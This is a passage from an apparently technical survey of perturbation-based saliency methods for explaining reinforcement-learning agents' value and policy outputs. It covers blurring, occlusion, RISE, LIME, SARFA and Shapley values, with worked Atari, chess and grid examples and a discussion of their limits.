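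The network then runs on the altered frame, with its memory of earlier frames unchanged. The score for the critic is

S_V(i, j) = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

The score for the actor uses the logits, which are the raw numbers uₐ that the network converts into a probability for each action a:

S_π(i, j) = ½ Σₐ (uₐ(I) − uₐ(I′))²

The logits gave sharper maps than the probabilities. The sum covers all the actions, whereas a later method, SARFA, measures effects specific to the chosen action.

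Scoring all 6,400 pixels would take 6,400 runs of the network. Because neighboring spots overlap heavily, Greydanus and colleagues scored only every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 16 × 16 = 256 runs, and then enlarged the resulting map to the size of the frame. *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (George, 2021) reused the method and enlarged the maps with bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of the nearest scores. Each run provides a score for both the actor and the critic.

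Squaring the change discards its sign. If blurring an object lowers the value from 5.0 to 4.6, the score is ½ × 0.4² = 0.08, the same as if the value had risen to 5.4. As with absolute derivatives, the critic's map therefore doesn't show whether an object is a target or a threat. Squaring also exaggerates large effects, since a change of 0.8 scores 0.32, four times as much as a change of 0.4. Plotting V(I) − V(I′) from the same 256 runs avoids both problems.

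Greydanus and colleagues developed the method because gradient maps of agents were generally poor. They argued that their score is also a kind of gradient, but in a more meaningful direction. By the Taylor approximation behind gradient maps, a slight blur changes the value by about Σₚ (∂V/∂Iₚ) · (I′ₚ − Iₚ), where p runs over the pixels. This sum measures how the value changes as the frame moves from the original towards the blurred version. The plain gradient may instead point towards a pattern of specks that means nothing in the game, and changing a frame in that direction tends to make it less realistic. The researchers hypothesized that their maps are easier to interpret because blurring is a local change with a visible meaning.

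The approximation holds only for small changes. If the blur makes an object unrecognizable, the score can include effects that the gradient doesn't capture, as happened when the tunnel closed completely. The score also misses large patches of uniform color, because blurring doesn't change their pixels and every term in the formula is therefore zero. A narrow tunnel in Breakout can still show up because the blur spreads the bricks' color into the gap.

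### What the maps showed in Atari games

Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to beat human baselines at Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, with γ = 0.99. They then made videos of the saliency maps, with the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red, and looked for patterns.

The actor's and critic's maps were often very different. As the Breakout agent trained, the actor's map came to highlight the ball and the paddle, while the critic's highlighted the upper left corner of the wall, where tunneling leads to high reward. This makes sense because the next move depends mostly on where the ball is going, while the expected return also depends on the state of the wall.

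In Space Invaders, the agent shoots at rows of aliens. The actor's map highlighted the next target while the critic's map still highlighted the spot where the agent had just destroyed an alien. The critic's map highlighted the new target only after the agent had fired at it, which the researchers interpreted as anticipation of the coming reward. Discounting can't fully explain the delay, because a reward 20 steps away still has 82% of its weight at γ = 0.99. Perhaps the critic's value estimate already included a reward for hitting some alien soon, so blurring one of many possible targets barely changed that estimate until the agent had fired at it.

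In one Breakout sequence, the critic's saliency map was nearly blank before the agent began to tunnel. Twenty frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall, and it continued to do so for the next 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues had expected possible tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game, but the agent seemed to enter a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. The timing suggests that the wall starts to affect the critic's value estimate when a tunnel becomes a realistic prospect. It doesn't show that the network understands tunnels in general, and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* later reported that moving the tunnel did not simply move the saliency pattern with it.

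The Pong maps show that a low score is easy to misread. The agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the agent prepared this shot, the maps highlighted its own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. After the shot, they highlighted only the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned to exploit the opponent's predictable movements and did not need to watch the ball closely. But the method blurs only the current frame, and the network's memory may still contain the ball's position and speed from earlier frames. A low score shows only that the current image of the ball adds little, so the ball may still be important.

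They also tested the memory by shrinking its contents by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this affected the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle, although they noted that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. An agent such as DQN, which receives a stack of four frames, raises a similar problem. Blurring the ball in only the newest frame leaves three clear pictures of it, while blurring the same spot in all four frames may blur the ball in only some of them.

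The maps also helped find faults in weak agents. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to follow the emptied corridors of the maze and ignore the ghosts. This led the researchers to look at the rewards, and they noticed that the agent received no direct penalty for being caught by a ghost. In the racing game Enduro, an agent's map highlighted the distant mountains instead of the car it should have avoided.

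### The hint-pixel test

These interpretations are hard to check, because nobody knows what the network uses. Greydanus and colleagues therefore built agents for which they knew part of what the network used. They added a row of "hint pixels" at the top of each frame, which encoded a strong expert agent's most likely move. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's moves, which an agent could do well just by reading the hints. They also trained control agents on frames with random hint pixels, so these agents had to learn from the game itself.

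After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, and the hint pixels stood out for the agents that could use them. This is good evidence that the method can find a strong, localized cue, but weaker evidence about the critic's maps, because the agents were learning to copy moves rather than predict reward. A planted cue in a fixed position is also much easier to find than a combination of features such as the ball's direction and the shape of the wall.

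The researchers then asked 31 students to compare videos of the two kinds of agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The question was which agent had the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. Two thirds of the students first thought that the hint-reading agent relied mainly on the ball, but after seeing the maps, two thirds correctly named the hint pixels. The maps helped, although everyone saw them on a second viewing and no group watched the plain videos twice for comparison. More than a third of the students still didn't identify the sound agent.

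### Covering patches with a constant color

The oldest and simplest perturbation is occlusion, which slides a small square of one color across the image. The score is V(I) − V(I′), so it is signed and has the same unit as the value. A positive score means covering the patch lowered the predicted reward.

Greydanus and colleagues objected that a grey square removes information but also adds a new color and new edges, and might make a classifier more confident that an image shows an elephant. Black is a more natural choice for Atari games. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that black resembles the background in most of these games, so a black square nearly deletes whatever it covers.

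In Breakout, however, a black square on the wall looks like missing bricks, and one inside the tunnel changes nothing because the tunnel is already black. A square over the tunnel's edge makes the tunnel look wider. None of these changes shows the effect of closing the tunnel, which would require painting bricks into the gap. A black baseline for integrated gradients has the same weakness.

Smaller patches give finer maps but take longer to compute. On the graphics card that Huber and colleagues used, one map of an 84 by 84 frame took about 11 seconds with single-pixel patches and 2.8 seconds with 2 by 2 patches. Even with 2 by 2 patches, a video of 2,000 frames takes more than an hour and a half.

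### Covering random combinations

Methods that remove one region at a time can miss features that substitute for each other. Suppose the wall has a tunnel at each end, and V is 4 if at least one tunnel is open and 0 if both are closed. When both are open, closing only one doesn't change V, so each tunnel scores 0, although together they account for all of the predicted reward. Detecting this requires removing several regions at once.

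Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed doing so with random masks. The program multiplies the image by a mask Mₖ that keeps some pixels and darkens others, records the output, and repeats this N times. With V in place of the class score, the score of pixel p is

S(p) = (1 / (N · E[M])) Σₖ V(I ⊙ Mₖ) · Mₖ(p)

where E[M] is the average value of the mask. If the masks contain only zeros and ones, this is simply the average output over the masks that keep the pixel, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows. With two interchangeable tunnels, each visible half of the time, the average value is 3 overall and 4 when the left tunnel is visible. The left tunnel therefore scores 1 more than an irrelevant pixel, and so does the right one.

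The scores need more care for a value than for a class probability. Suppose the ball contributes 1 to the value and the tunnel contributes 4, and the masks hide each of them half of the time. The average value is 4.5 when the tunnel is visible, 3 when the ball is visible, and 2.5 when an irrelevant pixel is visible. A map of these averages would make the irrelevant pixel look more than half as important as the tunnel. Subtracting the overall average of 2.5 gives scores of 2 for the tunnel, 0.5 for the ball and 0 for the irrelevant pixel. It also makes scores positive for features that raise the value and negative for features that lower it.

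Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which also removes random combinations but fits a simple model to the results. It divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighboring pixels, and greys out a different set of them in each sample. It then looks for a linear function g of the superpixels' presence or absence that matches the network's outputs, by minimizing

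Σ exp(−D² / σ²) · (V(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered image, z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which superpixels z still contains, and D is the distance between z and the original image. The exponential makes images closer to the original count more. A limit on the number of nonzero weights keeps the explanation short. The weights can be positive or negative. Ribeiro and colleagues designed the method for models that predict numbers as well as classifiers.

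A linear model can't represent every value function. For the two interchangeable tunnels, if all four combinations count equally, the best fit is 1 + 2 × left + 2 × right. It gives both tunnels credit, but it predicts 5 instead of 4 when both are open and 1 instead of 0 when both are closed. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered images and reporting it with the explanation. They also note that some properties don't correspond to any superpixel, such as the sepia tone that makes a photograph look old. Superpixels are also risky in Atari games, because a ball of a few pixels may be grouped with the background around it.

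### Removing whole objects

People describe a game in terms of balls and ghosts, not pixels. Li and colleagues therefore located the objects in each frame by comparing it with small template pictures that they had prepared by hand. They painted over one object at a time with the background color and computed

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₋ₒ, a)

where s₋ₒ is the frame without object o. They kept the sign. A positive w marks a "good" object, whose presence raises the predicted reward, and a negative w marks a "bad" one. If Q is 10 with a ghost on the screen and 14 without it, the ghost scores −4. A pellet whose removal lowers Q from 10 to 9.5 scores 0.5. With the squared score, the ghost would be the brightest object on the map, with nothing to show that it is a threat.

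The method is fast because a frame contains few objects. But it can only score objects that someone has made a template for, so it would not reveal that an agent relies on something unexpected, such as the mountains in Enduro.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, tested object maps of Ms. Pac-Man on 40 people. The participants judged whether a set of maps belonged to a video clip they had just seen, and were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then predicted the agent's next move, half of them using object maps and half using ordinary screenshots. Accuracy was 58.0% with the maps and 56.5% with the screenshots, a difference that was not significant.

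The results varied widely between clips. In one, 75% of the people with screenshots expected the agent to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of those with object maps correctly expected it to continue down towards some pellets. The maps may help most when an agent's priorities differ from a person's. But they left out the walls and didn't show what each object was, which put the people using them at a disadvantage.

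| Method | What replaces a region | Score for a value output | Sign | Altered frames per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local blur | A blurred copy | Half the squared change | Lost | 256 for an 80 by 80 frame |
| Occlusion | One color | Change in value | Kept | 1,764 for an 84 by 84 frame and 2 by 2 patches |
| RISE | Black, in random combinations | Average value while the pixel is visible | Kept if one subtracts the overall average | Hundreds to thousands |
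| LIME | Grey or black, in random combinations | Weight in a linear model | Kept | A thousand or more |
| Object saliency | The background color | Change in value | Kept | One per object |

### Frames that the game could never produce

All of these methods may show the network a picture unlike any in its training data. A game draws each frame from its internal state, such as the ball's position and the list of remaining bricks, but a perturbation changes the frame after it is drawn. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* points out that the changed frame may not correspond to any state of the game, and that the network's output for it may not be meaningful. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) classifies states by how unfamiliar they are. On-policy states are those the agent reaches by following its own policy, off-policy states lie outside its usual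 play, and unreachable states could never have come up in training.

Huber and colleagues found that their DQN agents sometimes assigned a higher value to a completely covered screen than to the real frame. So if removing part of a frame changes the value, the cause may be the lost information or how unusual the altered frame is.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, describe a classifier that gave the correct class a probability of 0.832 for a photograph of a freight car. The probability fell to 0.391 when a grey patch covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when grey shapes covered much of the background but left the car visible. Taken at face value, these numbers would mean that the background mattered more than the car.

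A gentler change, such as blurring, may instead leave the information in place. When Agarwal and Nguyen obscured the birds in 1,000 photographs, a classifier still named the right species in 26.4% of them after blurring, 13.3% after greying out and 4.4% after filling with random noise, compared with 92.3% of the originals. Petsiuk and colleagues also noted that a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. A dark area on a blur map may therefore mark something the network ignores or something it can still recognise after blurring.

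The methods deal with this conflict in different ways. Local blurring avoids sharp edges and changes only a small spot, but it may remove too little. RISE draws its masks on a coarse grid and enlarges them smoothly, because Petsiuk and colleagues worried that switching single pixels on and off could cause large, meaningless jumps in the output, but each mask may still darken half of the screen. LIME gives less weight to images that are far from the original, although this distance doesn't measure whether the game could produce them. Despite these precautions, the maps still depend on the replacement, and Huber and colleagues found in their benchmark that even blur maps were sensitive to the type of perturbation.

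Removing whole objects often gives a believable frame, but that frame may represent a different game situation. In Breakout, the ball is missing from the screen after the agent loses a life. Removing the ball from a frame may make the network respond as if the agent had just lost a life, and the resulting drop in predicted value doesn't show how much the ball's exact position mattered.

Agarwal and Nguyen instead filled the gaps with an inpainter, a generative network that generates plausible content from the rest of the picture. The classifier still recognized only 8.9% of the birds, and the pictures looked far more natural than those filled with noise. The inpainter did badly when it had to fill in the whole background around a bird, and added feathers and beaks to it. Generative models of game frames can also make mistakes. Saulières shows a Ms. Pac-Man frame that one such model produced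 to illustrate when the agent would move left instead of right, but Ms. Pac-Man is missing from it.

One can also average over many possible replacements. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, treat a removed feature as unknown and average the network's output over the values it might have had. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to draw these values from the states that the agent visits under its own policy. If C is the set of features that remain known, the value becomes

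v(C) = E[V(S) | S agrees with the present state on C]

When no features are known, v is the agent's average value over the states it visits. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in v when that feature becomes known, taken over all the orders in which the features could become known. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the value of the current state and the average value. In the tunnel example, if v is 0 when both tunnels are unknown and 4 when either or both are known, each tunnel has a Shapley value of 2.

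Every state in this average is one that the agent visits, but the method can give credit to features that the network ignores. Suppose the network uses only the number of bricks left, and the score on the screen always matches that number. The score then provides the same information as the bricks, so each receives half of the credit. Beechey and colleagues also describe a common alternative that draws the unknown features independently of the known ones. The score would then correctly receive no credit, but the network would have to evaluate frames in which the score doesn't match the bricks. The right choice depends on whether one wants to know what information predicts the value or which inputs the network uses. Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, since n features have 2ⁿ subsets, which is more than a million for 20 features and far too many to evaluate for thousands of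 pixels.

Researchers who control the simulator can edit the game's internal state and have the game draw the new frame. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* did this with Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games. The new frame is always consistent with the edited state, but the agent may never have seen anything like it, and the edit may change more than intended. For example, moving the player's character also changes its distance from every enemy. With a value network, researchers can also play on from both the original and the edited state many times, average the returns, and see whether the true value changed as much as the network's estimate. They can't do this with a blurred frame, because blurring doesn't produce a new game state to play from.

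## State value, action value and advantage: which output to explain

A feature that matters for one of an agent's outputs may not matter for another. For example, an agent in a driving game might predict a return of 10 for steering left and 9 for steering right, and always take the action with the higher value. If someone hides the clock that shows the time remaining, the predictions fall to 6 for left and 5 for right. The state value V falls from 10 to 6, so the clock is highlighted on a saliency map of V. But left is still better by 1, so the agent still steers left.

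Hiding a car in the right lane instead leaves the value of steering left at 10 but raises the value of steering right to 10.5, so the agent now steers right.

| | Everything visible | Clock hidden | Car hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values (left, right) | (10, 9) | (6, 5) | (10, 10.5) |
| State value | 10 | 6 | 10.5 |
| Left minus right | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Choice | Left | Left | Right |

On a map of V, the clock scores eight times as much as the car, or 64 times as much if the method squares the change. A map of Q(s, left) shows the clock and leaves out the car, although the car is the reason the agent didn't steer right. Both maps are accurate, because the predicted return does depend on the clock. But the agent's choice depends on the car, and only the difference between the action values shows that. Saulières sorts explanations by whether they concern a whole policy, a sequence of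 events or a single action. A map of V explains a predicted return, so it doesn't fit any of these categories.

The advantage removes whatever the actions have in common, so it seems suited to explaining a choice. But if the agent always takes the best action, V(s) equals the value of that action, so its advantage is always zero and a map of it would be blank. One then has to compare the chosen action with something else, such as the second-best action or the average of all actions.

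A map of Q(s,a) mixes features that affect the value of the state with features that affect the advantage of the action. Since Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a), the gradient of Q is the gradient of V plus the gradient of A, and the first can easily be much larger than the second. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) found that an agent playing Seaquest had an average state value of about 15, while the gap between its best and second-best actions averaged only about 0.04. A feature that shifts every action value by 1% therefore shifts them by about 0.15, nearly four times the average gap, without changing which action is best. The most suitable saliency method may also depend on the output, since different methods have suited state values and action values in tests.

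### Separate streams for value and advantage

Wang and colleagues designed a network, the dueling network, that computes the two parts separately. It starts with the same kind of convolutional layers as DQN and then splits into two streams. One stream outputs a single number, V(s), and the other outputs a number A(s,a) for each action. A final step combines them:

Q(s,a) = V(s) + ( A(s,a) − (1/n) Σₐ′ A(s,a′) )

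where n is the number of actions. Simply adding the two outputs wouldn't work well, because the network could add 100 to V and subtract 100 from every A without changing Q. Subtracting the average advantage settles how Q divides between the two parts. It also means that V is now the plain average of the action values. In the driving example, V would be 9.5 and the centered advantages would be +0.5 and −0.5. Subtracting the largest advantage instead would make V the value of the best action, but Wang and colleagues found that the average made training more stable.

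The dueling network was designed to learn faster rather than to make the agent easier to explain. Each update improves its estimate of the state value V, whichever action the agent took, whereas an update to an ordinary DQN adjusts the output for that action only. The dueling network beat a single-stream network of about the same size on 43 of 57 Atari games.

The two streams also made it easy to draw two saliency maps. Wang and colleagues took the absolute gradient of V, and of A for the best action, and showed the resulting maps at two moments in the racing game Enduro. In the first, with no car directly ahead, the value map highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was mostly dark, because steering made practically no difference. In the second, a car was immediately in front, and the advantage map lit up.

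This resembles the clock and the car in the example. The score may help predict how much reward remains, but it doesn't help the agent decide where to steer. Greydanus and colleagues later found a similar difference between actor and critic maps in Breakout. Still, the Enduro evidence is only two moments from one agent, judged by eye. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this kind of evidence as typical of saliency studies of agents.

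The value and advantage streams both estimate sums over the whole future, so their saliency maps don't separate early rewards from late ones. Steering into a car may reduce the agent's rewards for a long time afterwards, so the advantage can depend on distant rewards, and a car just ahead can lower V as well. The maps show which features affect the general level of the forecast and which affect the differences between actions.

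An advantage map should use the advantages after the network's final step has subtracted their average. Because of this subtraction, raw outputs of (3, 2) and (103, 102) lead to the same action values. If the raw outputs share an offset that varies with the scenery, their gradients will highlight the scenery even though the offset does not affect the action values.

More recent agents show a similar pattern. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) trained actor-critic agents on procedurally generated games at resolutions from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels, and drew gradient maps for the value and the policy. In one of their two main network designs, the policy maps became more focused as the resolution rose, while the value maps stayed broad. This difference arose even though the actor and critic shared an image encoder.

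The separation is not complete, however. *TDHook* (2025), which presents a software framework for interpreting networks, tested how well the hidden layers of an agent's policy and value networks could predict its actions as the agent balanced a double pendulum. The policy network gave better predictions, as expected, but the value network still did better than a predictor trained on the raw observations. So a value network may carry information about the action even though its output isn't used to choose it.

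### SARFA

Most agents don't have a separate advantage stream. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, introduced a method called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) that needs only the action values before and after a perturbation. It first converts the action values into shares that add up to 1, using a softmax. The share of the chosen action â is

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

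The first component is the drop in this share when state s is altered to s′, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â). Δp is zero for a feature that changes every action value by the same amount.

The second ingredient is a penalty for features that also rearrange the other actions. SARFA leaves out the chosen action, recomputes the shares of the rest, and measures how much they changed with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero if the shares are the same and grows as they move apart. It turns this into a similarity between 0 and 1, K = 1/(1 + D). The saliency of the feature is the harmonic mean of the two:

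S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so a feature scores highly only if it strongly affects the chosen action and barely changes the relative values of the other actions.

For example, if the driving game has a third action, braking, with a value of 9, the share of left is 0.576. Hiding the clock lowers all three values by 4 and leaves the share unchanged, so the clock scores 0. Hiding the car in the right lane reduces the share of left to 0.331, so Δp = 0.245. With left excluded, the shares of right and braking change from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.82, 0.18), which gives D = 0.22 and K = 0.82. The car's saliency is therefore 0.38, compared with 0.39 without the penalty.

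SARFA's penalty makes little difference here, but the reason for it is debatable. The car matters because it makes steering right a bad move, yet SARFA lowers the car's score because hiding the car changes the value of steering right. That makes sense for explaining what makes left a good move, but not for explaining why the agent preferred left to right.

The scores also depend on the units of reward. When the gap between two actions is 0.04, as in Seaquest, their shares are 0.51 and 0.49. If removing a feature reverses that gap, the agent's choice changes, but the feature's Δp is only 0.02 and its saliency about 0.04. Multiplying all rewards by 100 would leave the choices the same but raise the saliency to 0.98.

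Puri and colleagues illustrated SARFA with a chess position in which the program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so methods based on the change in V or Q highlight it. Removing a black pawn on c6 improves a different bishop move, so a map based on the whole policy highlights the pawn. SARFA leaves out both and highlights pieces such as the knight that protects the bishop.

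They then gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players of intermediate to strong club level, either without a map or with a map from one of three methods:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

The players did best with SARFA, and did worse with either of the other two maps than with no map. Puri and colleagues contradict their own figures when they write that the maps of Iyer and colleagues were slightly better than none, so at least part of the comparison is unreliable.

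In another test, three experts marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA agreed with the expert majority more closely than the other methods did. The full formula also did better than Δp or K alone, and better than their ordinary average, geometric mean or minimum. Removing a random piece that the experts considered unimportant left the agreement at 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But these tests show only that the maps pick out pieces that matter to people, and Stockfish could arrive at the same move in a different way. The version of Stockfish tested also searches through possible moves with a hand-designed scoring rule instead of a learned value network.

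The evidence for learned agents is thinner. In one Go position, SARFA highlighted four white stones that the agent was trying to capture and the black stones around them, while the blur-based score highlighted almost every stone on the board. In Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, the SARFA maps covered smaller areas than the blur maps. Puri and colleagues judged these examples by eye, and a smaller highlighted area isn't necessarily more accurate.

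Like other methods that change one feature at a time, SARFA can miss features that substitute for each other. In chess, it also removes pieces but never adds any, so it can't show that an empty square matters, even though a move often depends on one.

### Predicted reward and reward obtained

A feature can help predict the return without helping the agent earn it. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) show this with a two-row grid in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. The agent starts in the lower row and has to move north twice to reach the goal. Each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds 10, so the return is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row. The agent knows its column, x, and its row, y.

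The agent spends half of its time in each row, so without any information the predicted return is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row changes the prediction to 8, whether or not x is known, so the Shapley value of y for the prediction is −0.5. But going north is best everywhere, and the agent would still go north and obtain 8 if y were hidden from it. The Shapley value of y for the return obtained is therefore 0.

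To calculate the second kind of credit, Beechey and colleagues let the agent act with some features hidden. If it knows only the features in a set C, it chooses each action with the average probability it would have had in the states that match:

π_C(a|s) = E[π(a|S) | S agrees with s on C]

The agent follows this rule in state s and its normal policy in every other state. The Shapley calculation then uses the expected return under this combined policy instead of the predicted value. Any change in the result comes from the agent acting differently in s.

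The disagreement can also go the other way. In their tic-tac-toe example, the agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and the value of every state is 0. In one position, the opponent threatens to complete a line and the agent has to block. No square receives any credit for the predicted value, because the prediction is always 0, so a perfectly accurate saliency map of V would be blank. The opponent's two squares receive the most credit for the return obtained, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block and so lose the game.

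A feature's effect on the agent's behavior is a third thing to explain. The 2023 paper already calculated it separately, and in 2025 Beechey and colleagues brought all three into one framework. Their example is a vehicle that follows road signs, each giving a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign says right, 10 miles, but both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. At the second, the sign says left, 2 miles, and turning right takes the vehicle off the map. The rewards are the same as in the grid. The direction and the distance receive equal credit, so the table gives the credit for either one:

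| Sign | Probability of the turn taken | Return obtained | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

The first sign makes the vehicle turn right and has no effect on its reward, but it lowers the predicted reward because the destination is still far away. At the second junction, a vehicle that guessed would get 9 or −1, an average of 4. With the sign, it gets 9, and the sign's two features share the difference of 5.

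In a more complicated example, an agent learned to play Minesweeper on a 4 by 4 grid with two hidden mines. In the positions that Beechey and colleagues analyzed, only one opened square revealed where the second mine was, and it received the most credit both for the agent's move and for the return obtained. For the predicted return, however, opened squares received positive credit and unopened ones negative credit. More open squares usually mean less uncertainty and a better expected result, so the prediction depended largely on how far the game had progressed.

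The prediction is the right thing to explain for someone who wants to know what a value network uses, but the explanation should not be treated as a list of what the agent needs to play well. Measuring what the agent needs requires letting it act with less information, which takes far more computation than rerunning the network on altered inputs. Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, was already near the limit for exact calculation.

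Even exact Shapley values are easy to misread. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues explained why a taxi's vertical position mattered more to its performance than its horizontal position, but they later found that they had swapped the two results. Their explanation had sounded reasonable because it considered only some of the feature combinations that go into a Shapley value.

### Changing the baseline

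In the grid, y's credit of −0.5 comes from comparing the current prediction with the average of 8.5. Comparing it with the square directly above, where the value is 9, would give y a credit of −1, and comparing it with the other square in the lower row would give y a credit of 0. As with integrated gradients, the choice of baseline determines what the credit measures.

Using the average over the agent's own experience avoids having to pick a state, but it makes the credit depend on where the agent spends its time. If half of the games began in the upper row, the agent would be there two thirds of the time. The average prediction would rise to 8.67, and the credit for y would change from −0.5 to −0.67, even though the network and the input state stayed the same. This can mislead someone comparing maps from different stages of training, because the agent's behavior changes along with its network.

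This baseline also makes it impossible to rank features by their average signed credit. Beechey and colleagues prove that, for predictions, each feature's credit averages to zero over the states the agent visits. A feature that adds 3 in half of the states and subtracts 3 in the other half averages 0, the same as a feature the network never uses. Averaging the absolute credit avoids the cancellation but loses the direction of the effect.

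### Features that share or swap credit

If a method fills in hidden features from matching states, features that always occur together share the credit, as the bricks and the score did in Breakout. Filling in the hidden features independently avoids this, but only because the network then receives inputs that never occur.

Credit can also move from one feature to another when an agent is retrained. In the road-sign example, one value network might learn that the return is 9 if the distance is 2 miles and 8 otherwise, while another learns that it is 9 if the arrow points left and 8 otherwise. The two networks make identical predictions at both junctions. Filling in features independently gives all the credit to the distance in the first network and to the arrow in the second. Filling them in from matching states splits the credit equally between the two features in both networks, which hides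 a difference that would matter if someone put up a new sign.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem affects even very simple functions, and proves that scores for individual features can fail even with only one group of correlated features. It scores groups of features instead. In an Atari game, for example, one could treat the ball's pixels in all four frames as one feature, because the ball's positions in successive frames are closely related. A group score doesn't show how much each feature in the group contributed, and someone still has to decide which features belong together.

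### What the impossibility results rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their main theorem covers methods with two properties. The first is completeness, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline. The second is a form of linearity. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and the standard form of Shapley values have both properties.

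The Breakout tunnel shows why this causes trouble. Suppose V depends only on the width of the tunnel, is 0 when the tunnel is closed, and is 4 at the current width of 1.5. As the tunnel widens to 1.5, V might rise steadily to 4 and still be rising, reach 4 early and stay there, or climb to 6 and come back down to 4. Any complete method gives the tunnel a score of 4 in all three cases, even though making it slightly wider would raise V in the first, leave it unchanged in the second and lower it in the third.

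The theorem applies to any class of models flexible enough to include such functions, which covers neural networks of reasonable size. It also requires the baseline to include inputs outside the small range of changes in question. Suppose someone uses the score to decide between two possible ways the model might respond to small changes in a feature. Call the rate of correct answers when the first is true the specificity, and the rate when the second is true the sensitivity. In the worst case over all the models in the class,

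specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than tossing a coin. Value networks are flexible enough, and their outputs are real numbers, so the theorem covers them too. A high integrated-gradients score for the tunnel doesn't establish that a slightly wider tunnel would raise V, and a score of zero doesn't establish that V would stay the same.

Such a map can still be right. The score of 4, for example, correctly accounts for the difference between an open tunnel and a closed one. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so trained networks could be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether each method could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain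 gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

None of these networks belonged to a reinforcement-learning agent, and the image tests were about single pixels. A map might do better at finding a whole object, although the theorem also extends to groups of features. In the tests, integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with every feature at its minimum, but nobody could have known in advance which baseline to choose.

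The theorem doesn't apply to every method. A plain gradient correctly describes the effect of sufficiently small changes, and if the model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behavior. SARFA and local blurring fall outside the theorem because their scores don't add up to a difference in output, but this doesn't show that they are accurate.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on many altered inputs to find out. For a single feature, they show that n random changes will detect an effect of size ε with probability

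1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the largest change to the feature and L is a limit on how steeply the output can vary. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs are enough for a probability of 92%. This works well for a question about one feature, such as the tunnel's width, but the cost grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. With the same settings, ten pixels would take roughly 20,000 runs to pass 90%, and a value network whose output varies more steeply would need more.

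## Tests of whether saliency maps reflect what the agent uses

Researchers have three main ways to test whether saliency maps can be trusted. One is to replace the network's trained weights and check whether the map changes. Another is to change the input and check whether the output responds as expected from the map. The third is to show the maps to people and measure whether the maps help them understand the agent better.

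A map can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a program paints the ball red in every Breakout frame without running the agent's network. The pictures would look convincing, and for a good agent they would often mark a region that affects the value. But they would look the same for an agent that had learned nothing. An accurate map can also fail to help viewers, for example because they can't tell whether a bright object is a target or a threat.

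### Randomizing the trained weights

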